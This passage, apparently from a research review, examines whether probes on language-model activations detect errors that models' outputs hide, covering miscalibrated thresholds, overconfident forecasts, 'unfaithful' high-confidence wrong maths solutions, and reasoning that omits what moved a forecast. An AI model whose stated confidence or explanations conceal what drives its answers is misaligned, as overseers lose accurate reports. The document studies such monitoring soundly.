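| Highest probe score, true answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 |
| At least one of the 1,000 right | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 |

On average, the probe raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. The improvement is small next to a 40% gap in knowledge, and choosing by generation probability alone reached 22.3%. The comparison omits self-judgement, the output score that ranked answers best. Gemma had the largest gap in $K$ and gained the least from the probe. $K$ counts every correctly ordered pair, including those near the bottom of the list, whereas choosing an answer depends only on which candidate ranks first.

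The gain of 25 right answers per 1,000 questions is also a net figure, and Gekhman and colleagues did not separate the wrong answers that the probe corrected from the right answers that it replaced with wrong ones.

An earlier experiment in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) gives a rough idea of where the corrections occur. It sampled 30 answers per question and sorted the questions by the pattern of right and wrong answers. Using a probe to choose among the samples raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points on some types of error, including questions that the model mostly got wrong but sometimes got right, questions whose samples were split mainly between two answers, and questions that drew many different answers. The probe added little when most samples were already right, and it couldn't help when all 30 were wrong because there was no right answer to choose.

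The large gains come partly from how the groups were defined. In a group defined by mostly wrong answers, the model's usual answer is rarely right, so almost any change helps. The risk is in the mostly right group, where a mistaken choice replaces a right answer, and a small net gain there could hide quite a few of these mistakes. The 2024 probes were also trained on labelled answers to the same task they were tested on. On other tasks they did poorly, and they rarely beat scores computed from the model's output probabilities.

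### Overconfident forecasts

Overconfidence can also hide a model's errors. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied this in Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to predict news events. The model answered questions such as where a court hearing would take place and gave a probability for each answer. These probabilities averaged about 50%, but only about 37% of the answers were right.

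In one study, researchers trained a probe to predict whether a forecast would turn out right, and measured calibration error on 302 questions with ten forecasts each. They sorted the forecasts into ten bins by confidence and averaged the gaps between each bin's average confidence and its accuracy, giving larger bins more weight. The probe's calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated confidence. Forecasts with a stated confidence of 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those at 0.75 only 44%.

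But the probe was no better than the stated confidence at telling right forecasts from wrong ones (AUROC 0.756 versus 0.758). A lookup table that turned a stated confidence of 0.93 into 0.70 and 0.75 into 0.44 would remove much of the calibration error without reading any activations. At a threshold of 0.5, it would also create disagreements by rejecting every forecast stated at 0.75, although 44% of those were right. When a disagreement arises only from better calibration, the stated answer can therefore be right almost half the time.

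The probe also can't have been reading a hidden answer the way Gekhman and colleagues' probe may have, because the questions were about events after the articles in the prompt. The activations could contain at most a better estimate of the chance that the forecast was right.

The evidence that the probe ranks forecasts better than stated confidence does is stronger on other models. On GLM-4.5-Air, which had no special training for this task, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.783, compared with 0.691 for stated confidence. The probe kept its advantage when Sarfati and colleagues removed forecasts whose reasoning had already mentioned a probability. On the related GLM-4.7-Flash, the advantage after a similar check was too small to distinguish from chance. With the probe, calibration error fell from 0.255 to 0.102 on GLM-4.5-Air and from 0.287 to 0.054 on GLM-4.7-Flash.

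All of these probes were trained on thousands of labelled forecasts from the same collection of questions. The Eternis probe remained somewhat better calibrated than the stated confidence on sports questions (0.064 against 0.089) and on questions from Al Jazeera's news coverage (0.140 against 0.178). In a separate test, probes trained on ordinary maths problems transferred well to harder competition problems. On Qwen3-8B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.894, against 0.752 for the best output score. The gap was smaller for a version of Qwen3-8B trained to state its confidence accurately (0.929 against 0.865). Correcting that version's stated confidence with labels gave a lower calibration error than the probe (0.125 against 0.143).

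Sarfati and colleagues did not count individual conflicts, so their results don't reveal how often the probe doubted a forecast that came true.

The written reasoning did show one kind of concealment. Removing a news article from the prompt often moved the stated probability, but in 107 of the 460 cases with a clear move, the reasoning changed no more than it would by chance. The probe's score moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of those 107 cases, so the probe and the stated forecast mostly agreed, even though the explanation did not reflect the change.

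### Wrong reasoning with high stated confidence

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, report a much larger difference between a probe and stated confidence. They had models solve maths problems step by step and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.87 for correct solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones. On Qwen2.5-3B, the model they analysed in most detail, a probe at the end of the solution separated correct from wrong solutions with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.67 for stated confidence and 0.72 for the model's self-judgement.

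A solution counts as "unfaithful" if the model rated its confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 and the probe put the probability of error above 50%. Of the wrong solutions, 65% met both conditions. In one example, the model had to find the weekly milk total for cows that give 260 litres a day. It multiplied by 30 instead of 7 and rated its confidence at 5, while the probe put the probability of error at 0.93. Any attentive reader could find the mistake in the output, but the output expressed no doubt.

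The 65% measures coverage of wrong solutions, and interpreting it requires the matching figure for correct solutions, which Yuan and colleagues do not report. Given the average of 4.87, almost all correct solutions must have had high stated confidence, so the missing figure is roughly the share of them to which the probe gave an error probability above 50%. We can estimate that share from the AUROC if we assume that the scores for right and wrong solutions follow normal distributions with equal spread. An AUROC of 0.95 would put about 2% of correct solutions in the "unfaithful" region. In a smaller comparison in the same paper, on 89 solutions, the full-solution probe had an AUROC of only 0.80, which would raise the share to about 21%.

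Qwen2.5-3B solved 53% of the problems. Out of 100 solutions, the region would therefore contain about 31 wrong ones, along with 1 correct solution under the first estimate or 11 under the second. The stated answer would be wrong in 96% of these conflicts under the first estimate and 73% under the second. Either rate would make a conflict a useful warning, but under the second estimate, conflicts would also flag one correct solution in five.

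The probe may have learned to recognise hard problems rather than wrong answers, because each of its 100 training examples was a solution to a different problem. Gekhman and colleagues warned of this risk with this kind of training. To control for difficulty, Yuan and colleagues sampled five solutions to each of 50 problems and compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. On Qwen2.5-3B, the average error score was 0.48 for wrong solutions and 0.28 for right ones, a difference of 0.55 standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65. On Qwen2.5-14B, the averages were nearly equal, at 0.50 and 0.45. These comparisons used only 13 to 24 problems per model, but they suggest that much of the 0.95 came from differences between problems.

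The probe's poor results at choosing among solutions fit this interpretation. When it picked one of 12 solutions from Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy was 62%, compared with 56% for a random pick and 75% for the most common answer. On Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's choice was slightly worse than a random one. A score that mostly measures the difficulty of the problem can warn that an answer is probably wrong, but it does little to identify which of 12 answers is right.

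*Masked by Consensus* (2026) tested whether such a probe needs the model's own activations. It compared how well probes on the answering model and probes on other models predicted the answering model's errors. Models often fail on the same questions, so another model's activations can predict the failures quite well. To remove this effect, the paper looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On those questions, the model's own activations predicted errors about 5% better for factual questions and no better for mathematical reasoning. This makes hidden knowledge more plausible for Gekhman and colleagues' factual questions than for the maths solutions.

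Some of the highest scores in Yuan and colleagues' study may be due to its limit of 512 or 1,024 tokens per solution. The probe on Qwen2.5-72B had an AUROC of 0.977, but that model solved only 33% of the problems, fewer than the 1.5-billion-parameter version. If the larger model often reached the limit before giving an answer, a probe on the last token could have done very well by recognising unfinished text.

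The probes' performance also depended on the domain of their training labels. When trained on maths and tested on multiple-choice science questions, they had AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.55, close to chance.

### Detecting a fault and predicting a wrong answer

A probe can detect a fault almost perfectly and still be useless for predicting wrong answers. Goel and colleagues showed this with arithmetic problems of two to four steps. They replaced the model's answer to an early step with a wrong one, such as the result of 3 + 3 instead of 3 × 3, and let the model continue. They then trained probes to distinguish these corrupted contexts from clean ones.

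The best probe on each model had an AUROC above 0.98. When Goel and colleagues left one of five error types out of the training data, the probe still detected that type with an AUROC above 0.91, so it had learned something more general than what particular wrong numbers look like. The models' outputs showed almost no sign of the error. The four models that answered without extended reasoning never hedged, and when asked for their confidence, models mostly gave values near 0 or 10. Answers rated near 0 were wrong about as often as those rated near 10.

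Goel and colleagues then tested whether the same probe score could predict failure among corrupted contexts alone, and the AUROC fell to between 0.47 and 0.53. This is mainly because every context contained a fault, and the probe was meant to score all of them highly regardless of what the model did next. A corrupted step leads to a wrong final answer only if the model uses the wrong number, and the model may instead redo the calculation from the question.

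The models also failed most problems when the context was clean. Their accuracy was 23–31%, and corruption lowered it by 4–8 points. Suppose a model solves 27 of 100 clean problems and 21 of 100 corrupted ones. A detector that flags exactly the corrupted problems would be only slightly better than chance at finding wrong answers, because it would flag 52% of the wrong answers (79 of 152) and 44% of the right ones (21 of 48).

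Goel and colleagues counted a failure only when the model answered correctly with the clean context and incorrectly with the corrupted one. This isolates the damage done by the corruption, but it also means that a problem the model got wrong both times counted as a non-failure. With clean accuracy this low, most of the non-failures must have been wrong answers. An AUROC near 0.5 therefore means that the probe did not distinguish the answers spoiled by the corruption from the rest. It doesn't directly measure how well the probe separates right answers from wrong ones.

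The probe was trained and tested on the same kind of arithmetic problem, but its labels recorded corruption, not whether the final answer was correct, which is the important difference from the other studies. A probe trained on the correctness of final answers might have found a useful signal in the same activations, so the result doesn't contradict Gekhman and colleagues. It does rule out the inference that a model whose activations register a mistake must also carry a readable sign that its answer will be wrong.

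This is the only one of these studies that counts corrected and spoiled answers separately, although it does so for interventions triggered by the probe rather than for disagreements. On 65 corrupted problems, Qwen2.5-3B regenerated the previous step whenever the probe raised an alarm. This turned 21 wrong answers into right ones and 16 right answers into wrong ones, a net gain of five, so the changes did harm almost as often as good. Sampling four continuations and keeping the one with the lowest error score corrected four answers and spoiled one, which is a better ratio but too few cases to support a conclusion.

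Training on final answers does not remove the difficulty, because wrong answers can come from different kinds of fault. Subhnil and Belkhiter (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, examined wrong solutions from reasoning models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. At a midpoint threshold, a correctness probe on the 8B model missed 47% of the wrong solutions where another attempt would have succeeded and 81% of those where a single step had made the solution unrecoverable. A probe that used the same activations but was trained differently missed more of the first kind than of the second. The errors a probe exposes therefore depend heavily on how researchers train it, and the 65% coverage on Qwen2.5-3B's maths solutions may not carry over to a probe trained on other examples.

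## How much of the gap simpler explanations account for

A supervised probe learns from labelled examples of the task, while the model answers with whatever threshold the prompt produces. A probe can therefore outperform the model for reasons unrelated to hidden knowledge. The model's threshold may be wrong, the answer may contain visible signs of error, the question may be hard for every model, or the researchers may have read the output poorly. Studies from 2026 tested all four explanations, and each accounts for a good part of at least one gap.

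### Where Qwen3-0.6B lost the right answer

The logic test on which Qwen3-0.6B answered Yes every time is the most detailed case. Villuri and colleagues gave the model a numbered list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked it to say in one word whether the conclusion followed. Each of the 600 problems had a valid conclusion and an invalid one that differed by a single edit. Most edits added or removed a negation, and a few only swapped two nouns, such as "application" and "module".

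They then measured how much of the verdict remained at each stage between the activations and the answer. The first stage was a logistic probe on layer 18, which ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.964. The problems came from 30 logical structures, and they always tested the probe on a structure missing from its training data, so its score could not come from having memorized the test structure.

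Part of that score comes from how plausible a conclusion sounds, since a probe still reached 0.817 when the prompt left out the premises needed to check the conclusion. On conclusions in which two nouns had swapped roles, however, the AUROC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, so the model does seem to check at least some conclusions against the premises.

At the next stage, the logit margin had an AUROC of 0.887, so most of the information in the activations reached the model's scores for Yes and No. It was missing from the answers only because the threshold was misplaced. Moving the threshold raised accuracy to 81%, which closed 31 points of the 39.8-point gap between the answers and the probe.

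The correction doesn't need labels. Placing the threshold at the median margin, so that half of the answers became No, also gave 81.0% accuracy. Burns and colleagues applied the same correction in 2022, and it works when the researcher knows that half of the conclusions are valid. Adding four worked examples to the prompt had nearly the same effect. The examples moved the average margin from 4.64 standard deviations above the threshold to 0.01 and raised accuracy to 82%, while the AUROC hardly changed (0.880 before, 0.893 after).

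The larger models needed much less correction:

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when forced to pick Yes or No | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy after the threshold correction | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8B model's written answers were worse than the 4B model's because 113 of them contained neither Yes nor No, and Villuri and colleagues scored those as wrong. They made up 62% of the 8B model's 182 errors. Comparing a probe with these written answers would therefore show a large gap that is unrelated to what the model can work out.

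The probe's lead over the margin fell from 0.076 at 0.6B to 0.008 at 8B. Both scores were close to the maximum at 8B, so the small gap there can understate the larger model's hidden knowledge. The 8B model's margin put about 2% of valid–invalid pairs in the wrong order, and the probe removed roughly 40% of those mistakes, compared with about two thirds at 0.6B. Measured this way, the probe's advantage still declined, but much less sharply. The 95% interval for the 8B gap extends down to almost zero.

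Villuri and colleagues also varied the wording of the question, the answer words and the order of the options across five models. In the 90 combinations that used meaningful answer words, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from the threshold (a rank correlation of −0.93). When the average margin was more than about two standard deviations from the threshold, accuracy was at chance, however well the margin ranked the conclusions. A count of disagreements between a probe and a small model may therefore depend mostly on the prompt. A threshold fitted to one phrasing was also only 63–75% accurate on another when the two had very different offsets.

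Training a model to please users does not seem to explain the many Yes answers. The 0.6B model already favoured Yes before any instruction training, and the 4B model showed little bias towards either answer before or after it.

### Miscalibration, concealment and absence

When a model's answers are no better than chance, the AUROCs of its margin and of a probe help to explain why. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three regimes:

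| Regime | Margin | Probe | What could recover the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | High AUROC | High AUROC | A new threshold |
| Concealment | Near 0.5 | High AUROC | Access to the activations |
| Absence | Low | Equally low | Nothing a linear probe can find |

Only concealment matches the usual idea of hidden knowledge. In concealment, the activations contain the verdict, but the direction that produces the answer words doesn't pick it up, so changing the threshold can't help. Qwen3-0.6B's logic answers are mostly a case of miscalibration, with a little concealment in the remaining gap of 0.076.

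A second task tested whether the comparison could also give a negative result. An ant makes a series of moves on a grid, and the model has to say whether a stated final position is correct. Every wrong position was the right one for another problem, so the position alone didn't reveal whether it was correct. Qwen3-0.6B again answered Yes to everything. On paths of four to six steps, the margin had an AUROC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, which Villuri and colleagues count as absence. On paths of two or three steps, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704. This was the largest gap between the two in their experiments, and it appeared on problems the model could only just do.

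Some results fit none of the three regimes. When the prompt told Qwen3-4B to answer "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it didn't, the margin had an AUROC of 0.03 under one order of the options. The model separated valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly but gave each the wrong letter. Changing the threshold left accuracy at about 50%, though reversing the answers would have corrected nearly all of them. A probe would disagree with this model on almost every question and usually be right, but the disagreement would reveal only that the model had confused the letters.

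### A correction that recovered about half the gap

*Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (Yan, Wang and Pan, 2026) tested a similar correction on newer models and on problems with three possible answers (true, false and unknown). It scored each option by the combined probability of the answer word and the closing tag after it. Qwen3.5-9B gave "unknown" the highest score on 999 of 1,000 logic problems with unfamiliar vocabulary, so its accuracy was 33.3%.

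With three possible answers, the correction adds one number to every score for "true" and another to every score for "false", and leaves the scores for "unknown" unchanged. Yan and colleagues chose the two numbers so that the three answers came out equally often on a separate set of unlabelled problems. In one problem whose right answer was "true", the raw scores were −5.89 for "true" and −3.49 for "unknown". Adding 3.25 raised the score for "true" to −2.64, so the corrected answer was "true".

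The correction raised accuracy to 60.2%. It fixed 371 wrong answers and introduced 102 new errors, so it did far more than spread the answers evenly. Fitting it on only 25 unlabelled problems gave 58.0% on average. But a probe trained on labelled problems reached 83.0%, almost 23 points above the corrected accuracy. The correction closed about 54% of the original gap to that probe, compared with 78% in the Qwen3-0.6B case.

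Part of the collapse came from the scoring method. When Yan and colleagues scored only the first token of each answer, Qwen3.5-9B was 56.8% accurate with no correction. Leaving the closing tag out of the score would therefore have recovered most of the same points. On Qwen3.5-2B, however, first-token accuracy was also at chance.

Yan and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to distortions that vary from one problem to the next, which a constant correction cannot remove. That is plausible, but the probe also learned from 2,000 labelled problems, while the correction used none. The correction failed where the answers were not concentrated on one option. It gave Qwen3.5-9B no gain on a set of adversarial language problems, where the model was already 63.8% accurate.

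A similar fault may explain part of the gap in *Grounding Probes* (2026), in which models judged whether other models' text contained hallucinations. Linear probes on the judges had AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894 and did better than the judges' written verdicts, but one judge with 3 billion parameters almost never answered Yes.

### Errors that are visible in the text

Yes–no questions have the advantage that the answer itself contains no clues to whether it is correct. When a model writes a longer answer, a probe on its activations may respond to features of the text that any reader could see.

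Villuri and colleagues tested this by having models write the conclusions themselves. They trained one classifier on the activations and another on ten visible features of the answer, such as its length, format and completeness. For Qwen3-4B, the visible features predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the activations. Adding the activations to the visible features did not improve prediction. The models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, so the visible features already captured most of what a probe could detect.

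The choice of labels also affected the results. Two strong language models judged only 5.5% of the answers fully correct, whereas a keyword-overlap rule had accepted 15.7%, so at least 65% of the answers the rule accepted were wrong by the stricter standard. The probe looked better with the keyword labels (0.856, against 0.870 for the visible features) because those labels partly measured what the text looked like.

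This is an extreme case, since a model that is right 5.5% of the time produces plenty of obvious failures. The wrong solutions that Subhnil and Belkhiter studied came from reasoning models and were less obviously broken. Eleven features of the text, including how often the model checked its work or backtracked, still reached an AUROC of 0.78 on the 4B model and 0.77 on the 8B model, compared with 0.81 on both for the correctness probe. Adding the probe's score to the text features improved the prediction, so the score contained information the features missed.

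Adding the probe to the other information in this way is a better test than comparing the two separately, because a probe can predict errors well on its own and still duplicate information already available from the output. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, first predicted errors from the answer, its form and wording, the token scores, the agreement between repeated samples, the model's stated confidence and the prompt. They then added the activations and measured how much the AUROC rose.

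On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, adding activations to the baseline raised AUROC by 0.029 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.060 for Llama-3.1-8B. When the baseline also included Llama's full response, the gain shrank to 0.039, with a 95% interval of 0.026 to 0.052. On an open-ended task, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004. That task asked the models for catalogue numbers of software weaknesses and attack methods, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained a number that didn't exist. For Qwen2.5-7B, a classifier that saw only which numbers appeared in the answer had an AUROC of 0.983, which left almost no room for improvement, so the open-ended result is weak evidence about hidden knowledge. The multiple-choice gains are better evidence that activations add a modest amount of information.

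Activations do not always predict correctness measurably better than features of the question alone. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that activations predicted correctness 2.4 percentage points better than the best prompt-based baseline, but 2.5 points worse on questions about obscure subjects. Both differences were within the noise.

Output signals did much worse on the corrupted arithmetic problems of Goel and colleagues. They tried six uncertainty measures based on token probabilities, and none that they report detected the corrupted step with an AUROC above 0.70, while the probe's exceeded 0.98. But all six measure the model's uncertainty about its next words. A closer comparison would ask the model whether the earlier step was correct and measure its Yes–No margin, as Villuri and colleagues did for the conclusions they tested.

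### Predicting a model's errors from another model

A probe may also succeed because some questions are hard for almost any model. *Masked by Consensus* tested this with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on three sets of factual questions and two sets of maths problems. The probes read activations at the end of the question, before the model had answered. The activations came from the answering model, one of the other two models, or a text encoder, which turns text into numbers for search and comparison.

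On the full test sets, a model's own activations had little advantage in predicting its errors. In maths, activations from the other chat models and the text encoder predicted them just as well. On factual questions, the model's own activations were slightly better than the text encoder's, but for two of the three models they were no better than another chat model's. The exception was Gemma-2-9B, but its activations were also the best at predicting the other models' errors, so its lead may only mean that it represents questions in more detail.

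Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the maths problems. On the remaining questions, where only one of the two was right, the model's own activations did better in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. In maths they still had no consistent advantage, and they often did worse on the smaller of the two maths sets.

The factual advantage of about 5% is the share of the distance to a perfect score that the model's own activations closed, so a probe that starts near chance remains far from perfect. A further comparison in the paper, with Qwen-3-32B added as a source of activations, reports both this share and the difference in AUROC, which together imply the scores themselves. On full factual test sets, the three models' own probes had AUROCs of about 0.75 to 0.81 at their best layers. On the questions that divided the models,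 these fell to about 0.53 to 0.59, while the best probes on other models scored about 0.48 to 0.55. The private signal is real, but it barely separates right answers from wrong ones on the questions where it would be most useful.

Much of the rest seems to reflect the model's familiarity with the subject. When the paper reduced each question to its names and nouns, probes kept between 54% and 75% of their lead over chance on the three factual sets. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge. One class of false answers produced activations that largely overlapped with those of correct answers. Probes would tend to accept these errors, as the model does, so no disagreement would flag them.

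None of this removes the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found in 2025, because their probe ranked different answers to the same question.

### A claim that reversed with a stronger baseline

How a researcher reads a model's output can determine the result by itself. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) first reported that activations picked right answers far better than the models' own probabilities did. They have since retitled the paper *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not* and replaced that conclusion with nearly the opposite one in a new abstract.

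The method is close to a mass-mean probe fitted to 50 labelled questions, and it picks the candidate answer furthest along the probe's direction. On ARC-Challenge, which consists of school science questions, mostly with four options, it raised Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy from 48% to 80%.

The 48% came from cloze scoring, which puts each option after the question separately and measures the probability of the option's text. This is a poor way to ask a multiple-choice question because a correct option with unusual wording can get a low probability. The usual alternative lists all the options with letters and compares the probabilities of the letters.

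The revised version covers 12 models and includes lettered answers. On knowledge questions, the direction still beat cloze scoring in 34 of 36 comparisons, so the original observation holds up. But the direction did worse than the best lettered output in all 36, which changed the conclusion. The format may explain some of the lettered output's lead, because a lettered prompt shows the model every option at once, while in the first version the direction scored each option alone. Still, a claim that activations contain more than a model can express has to be tested against the best way of asking the model.

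Even in the first version, using the direction to choose among the models' five answers to each trivia question did not improve accuracy. It fell from 36.0% to 35.3%, although at least one of the five answers was right 46.7% of the time.

TruthfulQA, a set of questions with popular false answers, remains an exception in the revised version. In the first version, cloze scoring was 29–40% accurate on it and the direction was 72–81% accurate. The style of the answers may explain part of this gap. The web page *judging by the cover* describes a classifier that judges answers without using the question. It relies on six features of the answer, including length, hedging and whether it starts with a negation. It identified true answers with 68.9% accuracy on the two-option version of TruthfulQA, where chance is 50%.

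The two accuracies are not directly comparable, because Armstrong and colleagues used a version with more options per question. But a direction fitted to TruthfulQA answers could easily pick up the same cues. For three small models, a direction fitted to science questions raised TruthfulQA accuracy by only 5 to 13 points, while one fitted to TruthfulQA itself raised it by 38 to 45. This difference would appear if the second direction had captured the style of the dataset's true answers, or if the models represented popular errors separately. Testing the TruthfulQA direction only on questions that the six-feature classifier gets wrong would help distinguish these explanations.

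### The disagreements that remain

Correcting the threshold removes disagreements on items that the margin ranks correctly but places on the wrong side of the threshold. On Qwen3-0.6B, the accuracies imply that the probe and the output disagreed on 40% to 60% of the conclusions before the correction and 9% to 29% after it. The probe is still clearly more accurate, so the output must be wrong in at least 65% of the remaining disagreements.

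A misplaced threshold can explain very few of the disagreements between Qwen3-4B and the probe, because refitting the threshold raised the accuracy of the model's forced choices by only 0.4 points. The model answered 82 of the 1,200 items wrongly, and the probe was right on 52 of those (63.4%). The probe was 95.0% accurate overall, so it made 60 errors, 30 on items the model also got wrong and 30 on items the model got right. The two therefore disagreed on 82 items (by coincidence, also the number of the model's errors), and the model was wrong on 52 of them.

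The model and the probe were both wrong on 30 items, compared with about 4 expected if their errors were independent. The correlation $\rho$ is 0.39, somewhat higher than the average of 0.28 that Gorbett and colleagues found between mass-mean probes on different models, though they used a different task.

Disagreement between the probe and the model is a much more useful warning than the probe's 1.8-point advantage in accuracy suggests. A person who checked the 82 disputed items would find 52 errors, compared with about 6 in 82 items picked at random.

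A fairer comparison would be with checking the 82 items whose margins are closest to the threshold, which needs no probe. Villuri and colleagues don't report how many of those answers were wrong, but the margin's AUROC of 0.979 allows a rough estimate. If the margins of valid and invalid conclusions follow normal distributions with equal spread, about 34 of the 82 would be wrong. On that estimate, the model's own uncertainty already provides most of the warning, and the probe would find about 18 more errors for the same amount of checking.

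## Which side probes take when truth and the model's own judgement conflict

Qwen3-4B and the probe on its activations shared many more errors than independent mistakes would produce. This could happen if the probe had partly learned to recognise answers that the model endorses, meaning that the model replies Yes when asked whether they are correct. The model usually endorses right answers, so a probe trained to separate right answers from wrong ones can do well by detecting either correctness or endorsement, and its accuracy on ordinary data doesn't show which. If it detects endorsement, it will tend to accept the same wrong answers as the model, and disagreement between the two won't flag those errors.

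### The four-cell test

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated the two properties by collecting answers on which they conflict. Every answer falls into one of four cells:

| | Model endorses it | Model rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | A | B |
| Wrong answer | C | D |

Truth and the model's judgement conflict in cell B, which holds correct answers that the model rejects, and in cell C, which holds wrong answers that it endorses. A probe that tracks correctness should score the answers in B above those in C, and a probe that tracks the model's judgement should do the opposite. An AUROC above 0.5 for ranking C above B therefore means that the probe follows the model's judgement.

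Lu computed three directions from the average activations $\mu$ of the four cells:

$$W_{\text{mixed}} = \mu_A - \mu_D$$

$$W_{\text{self}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\mu_A - \mu_B) + (\mu_C - \mu_D)\right]$$

$$W_{\text{correct}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\mu_A - \mu_C) + (\mu_B - \mu_D)\right]$$

The self-judgement direction compares answers the model endorsed with answers it rejected, separately among right and wrong answers, and averages the two differences. The correctness direction does the same for right and wrong answers, separately among endorsed and rejected ones. The mixed direction compares right answers the model endorsed with wrong answers it rejected, and equals the sum of the other two.

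Suppose that activations consist of just two numbers. Correctness sets the first to 1 or −1, and endorsement sets the second to 2 or −2. The mixed direction is then (2, 4), the self-judgement direction (0, 4) and the correctness direction (2, 0), which give these scores:

| Answer | Activation | Mixed | Self-judgement | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right, endorsed | (1, 2) | 10 | 8 | 2 |
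| B: right, rejected | (1, −2) | −6 | −8 | 2 |
| C: wrong, endorsed | (−1, 2) | 6 | 8 | −2 |
| D: wrong, rejected | (−1, −2) | −10 | −8 | −2 |

If 90% of answers fall in A or D, a mixed probe with its threshold at zero is 90% accurate but wrong on every conflict.

A probe can pick up the model's own judgement even when it is trained only on truth labels. Suppose the first coordinate is 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, and the second is 2 for answers the model endorses and −2 for answers it rejects. If the model endorses 90 of 100 right answers and 50 of 100 wrong ones, the average right answer is (1, 1.6) and the average wrong answer is (−1, 0). An ordinary mass-mean probe points along the difference between these averages, (2, 1.6). It therefore scores right answers that the model rejects at −1.2 and wrong answers that the model endorses at 1.2.

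### What the probes followed

Lu tested four open chat models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, on 5,549 maths problems and 17,856 questions about which actor played a character in a film. Each model answered every question eight times. From each question with both right and wrong answers, Lu picked one of each at random and asked the model in a separate turn whether each was correct. Lu kept a pair only if both judgements were fairly confident, with Yes getting at least 70% or at most 30% of the probability. The probes used activations from the last token of the answer, before the model was asked about correctness. Pairing right and wrong answers to the same question keeps a probe from relying on the question's difficulty, the shortcut that *Masked by Consensus* examined.

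In the main test, directions were fitted on one subject and applied to conflicts in the other. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the middle-to-late layers. The "correctness only" column gives results for the mass-mean probe that used no self-judgement labels.

| Model | Fitted on → tested on | Correctness only: C above B | Self-judgement direction: C above B | Correctness direction: B above C |
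|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Maths → films | 0.722 | 0.750 | 0.300 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Films → maths | 0.653 | 0.670 | 0.368 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Maths → films | 0.794 | 0.823 | 0.222 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Films → maths | 0.567 | 0.572 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Maths → films | 0.721 | 0.708 | 0.286 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Films → maths | 0.788 | 0.781 | 0.215 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Maths → films | 0.874 | 0.928 | 0.167 |
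| OLMo-3-7B | Films → maths | 0.686 | 0.776 | 0.441 |

The correctness-only probe followed self-judgement in all eight comparisons. It did so nearly as closely as the direction built to follow self-judgement, and slightly more closely on Qwen2.5-14B. The mixed direction also ranked C above B in 91% of the cross-subject combinations of model and layer. The correctness direction did worse than chance everywhere. On OLMo-3-7B, for example, the correctness direction fitted to maths ranked the wrong-but-endorsed film answer higher about five times out of six.

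A probe trained on one subject and tested on another may track endorsement better than correctness. If a model represents correct sums and correct actors along different directions but uses the same direction to endorse both, only the endorsement part of the probe will transfer. The results for OLMo-3-7B hint at this. The model endorsed correct maths answers only 10 percentage points more often than wrong ones, the smallest gap in the data, yet its maths probe followed self-judgement on films more closely than any other.

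The tests within a single subject don't have this problem, and they gave similar results. On held-out questions, the self-judgement direction had AUROCs from 0.649 to 0.915. The correctness direction beat chance only for Llama-3.1-8B on maths, at 0.693, and scored between 0.219 and 0.483 in the other seven cases.

Lu also applied the maths and film directions to MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and to a two-option version of TruthfulQA. The self-judgement direction scored above 0.5 in all 16 cases (0.544 to 0.823), and the correctness direction scored below 0.5 in all 16 (0.206 to 0.487). In these tests Lu inserted each option's letter as if the model had chosen it, so the results are weaker evidence about answers that a model writes freely.

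The pattern survived adjustments for answer likelihood and length in all eight transfers between maths and films, so a preference for likely or long answers does not fully explain it. Shuffled labels and random directions did not reproduce it. To check whether the probes had just learned to anticipate the word "Yes", Lu had the models judge the MMLU and TruthfulQA answers with the letters X and Y, swapping their meanings between prompts. The self-judgement direction still did better in every case, although two of the models rejected only 13 and 4 correct MMLU answers. One of the 16 results, for OLMo-3-7B's film directions applied to TruthfulQA, disappeared when Lu adjusted for the option's probability and letter.

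### Why a correctness direction can fail

These results could suggest that activations contain no general information about correctness, but that would be a mistake. In a further analysis, Lu used all four cells and compared answers to the same question. With self-judgement held constant, right answers scored higher than wrong ones on the correctness direction in all eight transfers. Self-judgement just had a larger effect. For Qwen2.5-7B's maths direction applied to films, the fitted coefficients imply these average scores, roughly in standard deviations from the question's average:

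| | Endorsed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.50 | −0.15 |
| Wrong | 0.35 | −0.69 |

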